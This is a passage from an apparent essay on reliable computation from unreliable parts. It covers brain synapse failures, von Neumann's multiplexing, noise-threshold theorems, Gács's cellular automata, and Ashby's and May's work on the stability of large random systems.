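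Human connections may be much more dependable. In tissue surgically removed from the human temporal lobe, Hunt and colleagues (2023), in *Strong and reliable synaptic communication between pyramidal neurons*, found a failure rate of 0% for connections between upper-layer neurons, compared with 25% for similar connections in mice. These rates are for a whole connection between two cells, which can include several synapses, so they don't conflict with frequent failures at single terminals. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, gives another possible reason for the low failure rate. At one type of connection, human synapses have about six release sites at each active zone (the patch of membrane where release occurs), compared with about 1.6 in rats. If each site released on 30% of impulses, independently of the others, all six would fail together on only 12%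 of impulses, compared with 70% for a single site.

Extra sites do not guarantee a signal. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites data from cultured hippocampal neurons and the neocortex in which the chance of no release was still 30% to 40% with as many as ten sites. According to *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* (2023), most studies of connected cortical neurons used 2 millimolar calcium, but the fluid around the human brain can contain as little as 1.2 millimolar. Less calcium makes release less likely, so the 0% figure may be too low for a living brain.

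Neurons also respond differently when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus. Researchers usually measure this variation by dividing the variance of the number of impulses by its mean, and in living animals the result is often about one. At that level, a neuron that fires ten times on average typically deviates from that average by about three. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* argues that most of this variation could come from things experimenters fail to control or from measuring time from the wrong starting point. If so, much of what looks like noise is information about something else, and neurons are more reliable than this ratio implies.

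Cell loss is harder to explain away. In 1997, Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen used samples from 94 Danish brains to estimate that people lose about 10% of the neurons in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, between the ages of 20 and 90. From a starting total of roughly 20 billion, that is nearly one neuron a second. Because they could not count the neurons in the same brain at two ages, they compared different people, so differences between generations may account for some of the gap.

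### Averaging and feedback

A cortical neuron receives between 10,000 and 30,000 excitatory inputs, and a typical connection from another excitatory neuron raises its voltage by about half a millivolt. The neuron usually needs a rise of 10 millivolts or more to fire, so one missing input rarely changes whether it does.

Averaging across neurons also reduces error. The neuron that fires ten times, give or take three, has an error of about 32%. If neurons vary independently, the error of their average falls with the square root of their number, to about 3% for 100 such neurons and about 0.3% for 10,000. But if every pair has a correlation of just 0.01, a mild form of common-cause failure, the error never falls below about 3%, however many neurons the brain averages.

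Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, found that single neurons in a mouse's visual cortex did not reliably indicate the angle of a pattern the mouse could barely see, but that reliability rose quickly as more neurons were combined. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded hundreds of neurons at once while mice watched a moving stimulus. Information about its direction grew more slowly than the number of neurons, because the neurons shared some of their noise.

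Even so, the limit can be very fine. Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues recorded up to 50,000 neurons at a time for *High precision coding in visual cortex* (2021). In an earlier version of the work, they used the activity of about 20,000 neurons to distinguish angles 0.34 degrees apart, a difference nearly 100 times finer than mice can detect in behavioural tests. The mice's mistakes therefore seem to arise mostly after this stage, rather than from noisy neurons in the visual cortex.

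Averaging does not help against a disturbance that pushes every neuron the same way. Von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds at which his neurons fired, and still think, speak and walk. McCulloch offered an answer in *The Stability of Biological Systems* (1957), using small circuits of idealised neurons. When all the thresholds in such a circuit shift together, each neuron computes a different function, but the changes cancel and the circuit gives the same output as before. He estimated that about one in 16 random groups of three neurons would have this property, which suggests that evolution could have found it without much luck. This does not establish whether real brains work this way, and McCulloch described the investigation as unfinished.

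McCulloch also listed feedback among the sources of stability. Suppose a person reaches for a cup 30 centimetres away, and each movement misses by a tenth of the distance it was meant to cover. The first movement leaves the hand 3 centimetres off, the second 3 millimetres, and the third 0.3 millimetres. The person needs sight or touch to detect and correct each miss, but doesn't need to know which neuron or muscle caused it.

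The ACE was to calculate reciprocals in a similar way. To find 1/a, it would start with a guess u and repeatedly replace it with u(2 − au), which squares the relative error each time. An error of 1% becomes 0.01%, then one part in 100 million. If a passing fault spoiled a guess, later rounds would usually correct it, provided it was still between 0 and 2/a.

Feedback can correct only errors that show up soon enough to matter. Someone who has misremembered a telephone number may dial the wrong number exactly as they remember it and learn of the mistake only when a stranger answers.

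### How often people make mistakes

Engineers who assess hazardous plants need estimates of human error. One widely used set comes from HEART, a method that the British ergonomist J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s, which assigns a basic error rate to each type of task. The table applies four of these rates to a 100-step procedure, assuming that errors are independent. It shows the chance of finishing with no uncorrected error if people catch none of their mistakes, 60% of them (about the share Panko found for people checking spreadsheets), or 90%.

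| Type of task | Error rate per step | None caught | 60% caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, needing much understanding and skill | 16% | effectively zero | 0.1% | 20% |
| Fairly simple, done fast or with little attention | 9% | 0.008% | 2.6% | 40% |
| Routine, well practised and rapid | 2% | 13% | 45% | 82% |
| Completely familiar, in good conditions | 0.04% | 96% | 98% | 99.6% |

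In the routine procedure, a person who errs on 2% of steps makes two slips per run on average and has only a 13% chance of making none. Catching 60% of slips lowers the error rate to 0.8% and raises the chance of success to 45%. If a second check catches 60% of the remaining slips, the chance rises to 73%, though someone rereading their own work may well miss the same slip twice.

These rates are approximate (Williams gave a range of 0.7% to 4.5% for the routine task), and they probably already include some self-correction. HEART multiplies the basic rate by up to 11 when people lack the time to detect and correct their errors, so people, like Wiener's telephone exchange, become less reliable under load.

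### What the brain proves

The human brain is a counterexample to the claim that complexity and unreliable parts are enough to prevent human-level performance. Its synapses often fail to transmit and its neurons are mostly not replaced when they die, yet people set the standard for human-level performance.

A synapse that fails to release is not necessarily faulty. It may be a connection kept in reserve, and failing to release can save energy. Nobody knows what share of these failures are errors in the sense that a wrong pulse in a computer is an error. Even if none were, the argument that unreliable parts rule out human-level machines would still fail, because dying cells are a real loss and alcohol disturbs a great many neurons at once.

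A better rejoinder is that the brain shows only that such a system can exist, not that engineers can build one. The brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, with an enormous number of failures along the way. Neurons, unlike valves, continually replace their worn-out molecules, and a growing brain adjusts its connections to suit the cells it has. Neuroscientists still only partly understand how the brain stays reliable, so engineers cannot simply copy it.

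This is a good reason not to treat the brain as a blueprint, or as evidence that a machine like it will come soon or cheaply. But engineers often achieve a natural result by different means. Some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures and pressures. Chemists could not copy them, so they built factories that do the same at more than 400 degrees Celsius and over 100 times atmospheric pressure. These factories use a great deal of energy, and much of the world's food depends on them.

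Evolution may have methods that engineers lack, but to conclude that engineers cannot succeed, a critic would have to name an essential method and explain why no substitute could work. Averaging, feedback and signal restoration are poor candidates, since engineers already use all three. Early artificial networks also tolerated some cell loss, which had looked like a better candidate. In 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley at MIT ran the first computer simulations of neural networks and trained them to recognise simple patterns. Jack Copeland recounts in his introduction to Turing's 1948 report that they could destroy up to 10% of the neurons in a trained network at random without affecting its performance. Their networks had at most 128 neurons, far fewer than a brain has, and the computer running the simulation still had to work properly. Building reliable hardware from unreliable parts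 was a separate problem, and von Neumann estimated in 1952 that a brain using his own scheme would need a redundancy of thousands of lines for every signal.

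## Reliable machines from unreliable parts, from 1952

In von Neumann's 1948 scheme, three machines compared results after every operation, and he had to assume that the comparing equipment never failed. Von Neumann (1952) dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, five lectures given at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952 and published in 1956. He asked whether a machine can control its errors when every part makes them, including the parts that correct them.

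He described machines as networks of simple parts, which he called organs and later writers call gates. Each gate has a few inputs and one output, and each line between gates is either on or off. In any operation, a gate gives the wrong output with probability ε, whatever the other gates do. He only needed to consider values of ε up to one half, because a designer can use a gate that is usually wrong as a usually correct gate for the opposite function.

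### How a memory fades

His first example was a loop that stores one bit by sending it repeatedly through the same gate. On each cycle the gate flips the bit with probability ε, and after s cycles

chance that the bit is right − ½ = (1 − 2ε)^s × (starting chance − ½)

With ε at 0.5%, a bit that starts out correct has a 68% chance of being right after 100 cycles and a 50.3% chance after 500, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Von Neumann stressed that the output of such a machine is irrelevant rather than wrong, since a bit that was always wrong would be as informative as one that was always right. Any long chain of gates has the same problem unless something removes the errors along the way.

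### The majority organ

The remedy he tried first was a gate with three inputs whose output agrees with at least two of them. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η. If the inputs carry different messages, one wrong input may be enough to change the output, so the output error can be as high as ε + 3η. If all three should carry the same message, and they err independently, at least two must be wrong to mislead the gate. The probability of that is 3η² − 2η³, so

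output error = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose ε is 5% and the inputs are wrong 20% of the time. One round of voting reduces the error to 14.4%, a second to 10.0% and a third to 7.5%, and it eventually settles at 5.9%. But if ε is 20% and the inputs are wrong only 5% of the time, the error rises to 20% after one round, 26% after two and 30% after three, and continues towards 50%.

Voting can improve a signal only if the gate's error probability, ε, is below 1/6. At or above that level, voting makes every signal worse. Suppose the inputs are only slightly better than chance, wrong with probability ½ − b for some small b. A perfect vote multiplies the advantage b by 1.5, and the gate's own errors multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is more than 1, which requires ε to be below 1/6.

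A machine must also compute by combining lines that carry different messages, so von Neumann alternated voting with computing. His design makes three copies of everything up to a given point, takes majority votes on the results, and then performs the next operation. Since that operation can triple the error, the votes must first cut it to less than a third. This is possible only if ε is below 0.73%, and at that limit the lines are wrong 6% of the time. To hold the error at 2%, ε must be at most 0.41%.

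Von Neumann did not consider the 0.73% limit absolute, because more rounds of voting between operations would raise it. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, put the limit with repeated voting at 9.47%.

The number of gates required is a much bigger problem. Every operation needs three copies of everything before it, so a calculation with a depth of µ successive operations needs about 3^µ times as many gates. That is 59,049 times as many for a depth of 10. For a depth of 160, which von Neumann did not consider excessive, it is about 2 × 10^76 times as many, which he compared with the number of electrons in the universe. The final answer also comes out of a single gate, so it can never be more reliable than that gate. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, considered this first solution of logical importance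 only.

### Multiplexing

Von Neumann's second method avoids both problems by sending each signal on a bundle of N lines instead of a single line. The signal counts as yes if at least 93% of the lines are on, and as no if at most 7% are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. He calculated that 7% was the best cutoff.

To perform an operation on two bundles, the machine uses N gates side by side, each taking one line from each bundle. Errors spread at this stage because a gate may give a wrong output if either of its input lines is wrong. A second stage, the restoring organ, then brings the output bundle back towards all on or all off. Von Neumann compared this organ to an amplifier in an electrical circuit.

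He worked out the details for a gate now called NAND, whose output is off only when both inputs are on. Engineers can build any logical circuit from NAND gates alone. The hardest case is when both input bundles mean yes but only 93% of the lines in each are on. With ε at 0.5%, the average results are as follows:

1. The output bundle should be off, but a gate gives the right answer only if both its lines are on. About 13.9% of the output lines are wrongly on, well outside the permitted 7%.
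2. The restoring organ splits each line in two, shuffles the copies and feeds them in pairs to a second rank of N gates. This rank reverses the signal, so its lines should be on. A line is wrong mainly when both inputs were wrong, so the error falls to about 2.4%.
3. A third rank reverses the signal again. Here one wrong input is enough to cause an error, which rises to about 5.2%.

The average share of wrong lines in the bundle is 1.8 percentage points below the 7% limit. The actual share varies around this average, but the variation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of N. With 10,000 lines, the margin is about six times the typical variation, so the machine very rarely exceeds the limit. If ε is below 1.07%, the designer can make a malfunction as unlikely as they want by using a larger bundle. Above 1.07%, adding lines cannot bring the risk of malfunction below a fixed floor.

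The shuffling matters because lines from the same gate carry the same errors. If they went into another gate together, that gate would compare an error with its own copy. The danger is greatest in a machine with feedback, which von Neumann said might remember its mistakes and perpetuate them. Without shuffling, a multiplexed memory loop is N separate loops, and each loses its stored value as quickly as it would alone.

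But a real machine has fixed wires, and von Neumann did not prove that a fixed wiring could mix the errors well enough. He suggested numbering the lines in binary and moving the last digit of each number to the front. The mathematician Nicholas Pippenger later gave an explicit construction. According to *Oversquashing in GNNs through the lens of information contraction and graph expansion* (2022), it uses majority gates as "expanders". In an expander, the wires from any small group of lines lead to many different gates, so a cluster of errors cannot stay together.

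### Fourteen thousand lines

The table gives von Neumann's estimates of how often one multiplexed operation malfunctions when ε is 0.5%. Michael Godfrey, who edited a corrected text in 2010, found that the original figures did not quite follow from the formula and recalculated them.

| Lines in a bundle | Chance of malfunction, original | Chance of malfunction, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^-2 | 2.98 × 10^-2 |
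| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10^-3 | 3.08 × 10^-3 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10^-4 | 3.68 × 10^-4 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^-6 | 6.10 × 10^-6 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^-10 | 2.90 × 10^-10 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^-19 | 9.20 × 10^-19 |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10^-23 | 5.52 × 10^-23 |

He then applied the table to a computer with 2,500 valves, each acting once every five microseconds, and required it to run for eight hours between errors. The valves perform 1.4 × 10^13 operations in that time, so the chance of malfunction per operation must be about 7 × 10^-14. This requires bundles of about 14,000 lines. Adding a quarter more lines to each bundle would make the machine 1,600 times as reliable.

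For the brain, he assumed 10^13 basic parts, counting nerve fibre endings as well as neurons, each acting ten times a second. People do not ordinarily show gross errors of this kind, so he required 10,000 years between errors. The parts would perform 3.2 × 10^25 operations in that time, which requires bundles of about 28,000 lines. If the 10^13 parts already include the redundant ones, fewer separate operations need protecting and 23,000 lines are enough. Requiring only six months between errors reduces the figure only to 19,000.

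The number of lines needed in each bundle grows slowly with the number of operations between errors. In the two examples, the brain performs more than two trillion times as many operations between errors as the computer, but its bundles need only twice as many lines.

However, the method requires a lot of hardware from the start. Each gate becomes three ranks of N gates, so the small computer would need about 105 million valves instead of 2,500. At ENIAC's power consumption per valve, it would draw about 900,000 kilowatts. Von Neumann concluded that such techniques were "impractical for present technologies of componentry", but he thought they might suit some future technology. He also thought their size did not necessarily make them unreasonable for the nervous system.

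These numbers are so large partly because he assumed such poor parts. At 200,000 operations a second, a valve that erred once in 200 operations would go wrong 1,000 times a second, and nobody would have built a computer out of such valves. His 1948 scheme assumed parts that fail once in 10^10 operations, and it needed only three machines.

Von Neumann doubted that the brain actually used multiplexing, which he thought followed too rigid a plan. He suggested that the share of a bundle's lines that are on might instead represent a quantity, much as a nerve's firing rate does. A bundle of 20,000 lines would then be accurate only to about 1% after one operation, and the errors would build up. But he estimated that a signal might cross only about ten synapses from the sense organs through the brain to the muscles, so poor accuracy may be tolerable. He advised taking even plausible explanations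 of the nervous system "with a very large grain of salt".

### Moore and Shannon's relays

Edward Moore and Claude Shannon found a method that needs far less redundancy, but for a different kind of part. Their 1956 paper, *Reliable Circuits Using Less Reliable Relays*, is about relays, which are electromagnetic switches. A current through a relay's coil should close a contact, but sometimes the contact stays open, and sometimes it closes without a current.

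Suppose a designer replaces one contact with four, arranged as two parallel branches with two contacts in each. Current gets through if both contacts in either branch are closed. If each contact is closed with probability p, then

chance that the group is closed = 1 − (1 − p²)² = 2p² − p⁴

If each contact is in the wrong state 0.5% of the time, whether it should be open or closed, a group of four is closed only 0.005% of the time when it should be open, and open about 0.01% of the time when it should be closed. Replacing each contact with another group of four, and repeating the process, reduces both error rates very quickly. With 64 contacts the larger error rate is below 10^-14, and with 256 it is below 10^-27. By Shannon's figure, von Neumann's multiplexing needed 60,000 parts to reach 10^-20 from the same 0.5%.

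Moore and Shannon proved that designers can make circuits as reliable as they like from relays of any quality, as long as the current in the coil changes the probability that the contact is closed. Relays have no noise threshold like the one von Neumann found for gates, because the wiring between contacts determines the outcome and no separate gate has to count their votes. The model assumes that wires never fail.

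### McCulloch's complaint

In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, McCulloch recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings. Von Neumann's scheme was reliable enough only if neurons made fewer mistakes than he thought real ones did, and it needed far too many neurons for each signal. He asked McCulloch to work on the problem, and McCulloch spent five years on it, mostly alone, before the first of a dozen collaborators joined him.

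McCulloch blamed the result on three of von Neumann's assumptions. The first was that every neuron computed the same logical function, which ruled out choosing functions whose errors would cancel. The second was that each neuron had only two inputs, when real neurons have thousands. The third was that errors appeared on a neuron's output independently of its inputs.

The last assumption may understate a neuron's reliability. If the threshold at which a neuron fires shifts slightly, its output changes only for some inputs. For a neuron with two inputs, it changes for just one of the four possible combinations. McCulloch, Gesteland and colleagues, in *Three of von Neumann's Biological Questions*, used this to design groups of three neurons. Suppose each threshold shifts with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, and all four combinations are equally common. A single neuron then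 errs 2.5% of the time, and the best group of three errs 0.25% of the time.

McCulloch called circuits like those in his answer to the whiskey question "logically stable" because they give the same output when all thresholds shift together. When the thresholds shift independently, as in the example, even the best stable groups are wrong 2.25% of the time, hardly less often than a single neuron. A group that withstands a shared shift may therefore give little protection against independent faults. Stability also has limits, at which the output neuron either always fires or never does. McCulloch identified these limits with convulsion and coma.

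This was only a partial answer to von Neumann. McCulloch and colleagues acknowledged that none of their groups improved reliability from one rank to the next under his assumption that a neuron errs with the same probability whatever its inputs. They argued that their neurons were more realistic.

Extra inputs helped even under von Neumann's condition. McCulloch noted that dying neurons often send out impulses unrelated to their inputs, so errors can occur even when the inputs are correct. His colleague Leo Verbeek connected every line in a bundle to every neuron in the next rank. McCulloch reported that Verbeek needed only 10 neurons per rank, instead of 5,000, to reduce errors from one in 200 to one in a million. Each neuron takes a vote over the whole bundle, so a few wrong lines have no effect on the next rank. The only remaining errors are those the ten neurons have just made, and the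 chance that four or more of them err at once is about one in eight million.

Repeating a message ten times is inefficient, so Jack Cowan and Shmuel Winograd used error-correcting codes, which spread several messages over a group of lines so that all of them can be recovered even when some lines are wrong. In their design, each rank of neurons decodes its inputs, computes, and encodes the result for the next rank. No neuron has a fixed job, and McCulloch compared asking what one neuron does to asking what the third letter of English words does.

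This gain in reliability requires many more connections. Verbeek's result and Cowan and Winograd's also depend on a neuron with many inputs being as reliable as one with two. If each extra connection adds errors, much of the gain may disappear.

### Exact noise thresholds

Von Neumann had shown that voting with three-input gates fails once ε reaches one sixth, but he had not ruled out other methods. Pippenger (1988) proved the first general limit in *Reliable computation by formulas in the presence of noise*. It applied to formulas, which are circuits where each gate sends its output to only one other gate. If gates have k inputs, reliable formulas are impossible once ε reaches ½ − 1/(2k), whatever the gates compute. For three inputs this is one third, so the actual limit for three-input formulas was between one sixth and one third.

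Hajek and Weller found the exact threshold for three-input formulas, which is one sixth. "Reliable" here means only that the chance of error stays below some fixed level under 50%, however complicated the function is.

Their proof reduces the problem to preserving a bit through many layers of gates. In a formula of three-input gates, at most 3^(L−1) inputs can enter within the last L − 1 layers. If the answer depends on more inputs than that, at least one must pass through L or more layers. They proved that when ε is at least one sixth, no three-input gate preserves a bit better than a majority vote, and even majority votes lose the bit over many layers. If ε is 20%, for example, any formula for a function that depends on 19,684 inputs must be wrong at least 42% of the time for some combination of input values.

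Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the exact result to gates with any odd number of inputs. The threshold rises towards one half as the number of inputs grows. Gates with an even number of inputs are harder because a vote can be tied. For two inputs, Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found a threshold of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.86%, for formulas made only of NAND gates. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no other choice of two-input gates tolerates more noise.

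The table compares these thresholds with the best general limit for circuits, which may use a result more than once. Evans and Schulman had proved earlier that no circuit can be reliable if ε reaches ½ − 1/(2√k).

| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for formulas | Level at which every circuit fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |
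| 101 | 43.8% | 45.0% |

The argument for circuits limits how much information about an input can reach the output. Sun (2025) explains in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* that a gate with error rate ε passes on at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information it receives about any one input. If each gate has k inputs, at most k^d paths connect the output to an input d layers away, so the output carries at most (k(1 − 2ε)²)^d bits about that input. With three inputs per gate and ε at 25%, this limit is 0.75^d bits, or about 0.003 bits after 20 layers.

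Nobody has closed the gap between the two columns. Unger conjectured that the threshold for two-input formulas also holds for circuits. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) extends the information argument to gates whose signals take more than two values. There are also threshold theorems for quantum computers.

The positive results for three-input gates depend on the gates being what Hajek and Weller called "reliably unreliable". Their construction needs every gate to fail with probability exactly ε, because it relies on knowing where the error will settle. If gates may also fail less often than ε, the best guarantee they could cite was for ε below 8.4%. Gates that fail too rarely are not a practical problem, but the exact threshold of one sixth depends on this fixed failure probability.

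The error rate at which reliable computation becomes impossible also depends on which gates are noisy. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) considers formulas in which AND gates make errors but XOR gates, which test whether two inputs differ, are perfect. The threshold is then one sixth, or about 16.7%, compared with 8.86% when every two-input gate is noisy.

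Real parts usually fail far less often than all these limits allow. Telephone engineers of the 1940s accepted relays that failed once in 10^8 operations, about a million times less often than multiplexing allows. The neurons in the previous section look closer to the limits, since single synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter. But if the formula for odd numbers of inputs applied to a neuron with 10,001 inputs, the limit on its error rate would be about 49%. The comparison is loose because a silent synapse is a missing input, not a wrong output.

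### What reliability costs

To be reliable, a machine that performs n operations needs the chance of failure in each to be well below 1/n. Below the threshold, multiplexing makes that chance fall exponentially as bundles grow, so the number of lines per bundle only has to grow with the logarithm of n. On the order of n log n unreliable gates can therefore do the work of n perfect ones. Roland Dobrushin and S. I. Ortyukov proved a rigorous version of this upper bound in 1977.

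They also argued that some functions need this much. One example is the parity function, which indicates whether an odd number of inputs are on, so one misread input makes the answer wrong. If each input goes to m gates, the probability that all m err together is ε^m, and the rest of the circuit then receives no information about that input's true value. With a million inputs and ε at 0.5%, sending each input to two gates leaves about 25 inputs misread on average, and sending it to three leaves 0.125. With a trillion inputs, even five gates leave about three misread, so each input must go to six.

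Pippenger, George Stamoulis and John Tsitsiklis later found a mistake in the 1977 proof of the lower bound and gave a correct proof for parity. Reischuk and Schmeltz (1991), in *Reliable computation with noisy circuits and decision trees*, proved a general version. If c inputs can each change the answer when the others stay fixed, the circuit needs at least on the order of c log c gates. However, Pippenger had shown in 1985 that for most functions a constant-factor increase in gates is enough.

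The logarithm adds very little overhead, as with the repeated checks in the first section. The upper bound contradicts premise 3 of the reliability argument for any machine that meets the conditions of these theorems, because the machine can remove errors as fast as they arise using resources that grow only slightly faster than the machine.

Correction also takes time because it adds layers to the circuit. Following Evans and Schulman, Sun derives a lower bound on this extra depth. With two inputs per gate and ε at 0.5%, a large reliable circuit may need to be only about 3% deeper than a perfect one, but at 5% it must be at least 44% deeper. Known designs needed much more extra depth than the lower bounds required. Hajek and Weller calculated that with three-input gates and ε at 0.1%, von Neumann's method used about 31% of its layers for correction, while the best lower bound at the time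 was 0.2%.

Storing information reliably can take fewer parts than computing with it. In *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968), Michael Taylor used error-correcting codes to build memories from noisy parts. According to Gács's *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (1986), Taylor's design needs only a constant number of parts per stored bit, and A. V. Kuznetsov later extended its storage time to grow exponentially with the size of the memory.

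### Machines without long wires

All these designs assume perfect wiring. Gács objected that their connections are too intricate to fit into three-dimensional space with wires of constant length, and that longer wires are more likely to fail. He therefore studied cellular automata, which are rows or grids of identical cells. At each step, every cell takes a new state that depends only on its own state and those of its near neighbours, so the machine needs no long wires. Every part of the machine is assumed to be capable of error.

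In two dimensions, a simple rule can preserve a bit. Each cell takes the majority state among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. Andrei Toom proved that if errors are rare enough, a grid that starts with all cells in the same state will mostly stay that way. An island of wrong cells shrinks from its north-eastern corner until it disappears.

A single row of cells is much harder to protect. If each cell takes the majority value of itself and its two neighbours, a lone wrong cell is corrected, but two adjacent wrong cells keep each other wrong. With an error rate of p, such pairs spoil the memory after roughly 1/p² steps. Many researchers believed that no uniform row of noisy cells, however long, could store information indefinitely. This belief, known as the "positive rates conjecture", amounted to a reliability argument against one-dimensional machines.

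The conjecture was false. Georgy Kurdyumov sketched a counterexample in 1978, and Gács built one in full. He organised the cells into blocks that each simulate a single, more reliable cell. The simulated cells form larger blocks that simulate still more reliable cells, and so on. The larger the block, the larger the clusters of errors it can repair. This organisation exists only in the states of the cells, so errors can damage it too, and it has to repair itself. One main difficulty, according to *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021), is that a long run of errors can look like a valid block.

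Gács's row of cells can also perform any computation, with extra space and time that both grow as a power of the logarithm of the task's size. But the proof works only if the error rate is extremely small, and the construction is very complicated. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, wrote that finding a simpler example was still an open challenge. The result settles a question of principle, but engineers would have good reason to prefer two or three dimensions.

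No finite machine of this kind can store information forever, because eventually every cell will err in the same step and erase everything. But with 100 cells that each err 1% of the time, this takes about 10^200 steps on average. Gács noted that the storage time of a finite row can be at most exponential in its length, which still leaves plenty of time for useful work.

### The assumptions behind the theorems

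Von Neumann called it unrealistic to give every neuron a constant error rate, since the rate may vary with the inputs, the time, the surroundings and the neuron's history. Some of this variation is harmless, since Gács did not require errors to be fully independent. He assumed only that the chance that errors occur at all m chosen places and times is at most p^m. Errors can influence one another under this condition, but large groups of them must be extremely rare.

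A common-cause failure breaks the condition. If p is one in a thousand, the chance that ten particular cells fail together must be no more than 10^-30, but a power cut that stops all ten is far more likely than that. Suppose a voltage drop pushes a tenth of the lines in every bundle the wrong way once in a billion operations. Von Neumann's table gives fewer than one malfunction in 10^18 operations with 20,000 lines, but the machine would malfunction about a billion times as often. Adding lines would not help, because the voltage drop would still affect a tenth of them. Voting among language models has the same problem when the models make the same mistakes.

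The theorems also mostly cover gates that give a wrong output once and then work normally. Gács noted that permanent failures may matter more in practice but had received less general study. Redundancy does not correct mistakes in the design or what Turing called errors of conclusion.

The most important assumption for the reliability argument is that the component error rate, ε, does not depend on the size of the machine. If larger machines run hotter, need longer wires or send more traffic through each part, ε may rise with size until it crosses the threshold. A critic could base a new version of the argument on this, but would have to show that the rise is unavoidable. Gács's cells avoid one source of the rise, longer wires, because each cell connects only to its neighbours however long the row becomes.

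## Whether large connected systems are unstable, from 1952

A network whose parts all work perfectly can still fail if they drive one another away from balance, as in the circular processes that worried Wiener. Ashby tried to calculate how likely this becomes as a network grows. He found that a large network wired at random is almost certain to be unstable, which at first seems to strongly support the reliability argument.

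### Growth and decay in two variables

Suppose x and y are two quantities, each measured as a distance from its balance point. Each returns to balance if left alone, but each also affects the other:

dx/dt = −x + ay

dy/dt = x − y

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and a is the strength of y's effect on x. Ashby used equations like these in *Design for a Brain* (1952) to show that changing one connection can make a stable system unstable.

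Certain mixtures of x and y keep the same proportions as they change, and each grows or shrinks by a factor of e^(λt) in time t, where the rate λ is called an eigenvalue. The two eigenvalues here are −1 + √a and −1 − √a. When a is 0.25, they are −0.5 and −1.5, so less than 1% of a disturbance remains after ten units of time. When a is 2, they are about 0.41 and −2.41, and the mixture with the positive eigenvalue grows to 63 times its original size in the same time.

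If a is negative, its square root is imaginary. With a at −4, the eigenvalues are −1 + 2i and −1 − 2i, where i is the square root of −1. The imaginary part makes the disturbance swing back and forth, while the real part, −1, makes it shrink. A system like this is stable if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. A connection of −4 is twice as strong as a connection of 2, but the system remains stable because x pushes y up and y then pushes x back down.

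Testing the parts separately does not show whether the whole is stable. Ashby gave an example with three variables in which each variable and every pair is stable, but the three together are not. He also connected two unstable systems to make a stable one. Finally, he described a stable system of three variables that becomes unstable if one of them sticks at a fixed value, so a single jammed part could start a runaway among parts that still work.

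### Systems assembled at random

Ashby wanted to know how a brain with ten billion nerve cells could be stable without improbable luck. He filled square grids with random whole numbers from −9 to 9, each representing the effect of one variable on another or on itself, and tested each grid for stability. With two variables, one system in four is stable, because the eigenvalues must have a negative sum and a positive product, and each condition holds half the time. If every variable is stable by itself, three in four are stable.

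The work of testing a system grew with roughly the fifth power of the number of variables, so he could test only small systems. He admitted that his results proved little, but suggested assuming that a large system is unstable without evidence to the contrary. Weintraub and Makridakis (1971), in *On the synthesis of general systems*, found that the chance of stability falls exponentially as the number of variables grows.

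Mark Gardner, working under Ashby at the University of Illinois, repeated the test on a computer for *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (1968). He made every variable stable by itself and drew the strengths of the connections at random from −1 to 1. The table shows his results for systems in which every variable was connected to every other.

| Variables | Systems tested | Share stable |
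|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | 75% |
| 3 | 152 | 55% |
| 4 | 49 | 33% |
| 5 | 36 | 25% |
| 6 | 54 | 6% |

Gardner then removed connections. To have a 75% chance of stability, a system of three variables had to lack about 37% of its possible connections, a system of six about 74%, and a system of ten about 83%. In small systems the chance of stability rose smoothly as connections were removed. With ten variables it jumped from almost zero to almost 100% when about 85% of the connections were missing. That figure is approximate because checking one ten-variable system took more than a minute of computer time, so he could not check many. Gardner and Ashby published the finding in *Nature* in 1970, for systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables.

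### May's criterion

In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May derived a formula for large systems. Let n be the number of variables and let C, the connectance, be the probability that one variable directly affects another. Let σ be the typical strength of an effect (its root mean square), with positive and negative effects equally likely. May gave every variable a damping rate of 1, which means that a disturbance to that variable alone would shrink by a factor of e in one unit of time. If n is large, the system is almost certainly stable when

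σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when σ√(nC) is greater than 1.

About nC other variables affect each variable. Their effects have random signs and partly cancel, so the typical total grows only with the square root of their number. The system becomes unstable when this total exceeds the damping. Thorne (2026) explains in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited* that the eigenvalues of the random connections alone fill a disk of radius σ√(nC). Damping moves the disk one unit to the left, so every eigenvalue has a negative real part only if the radius is less than 1.

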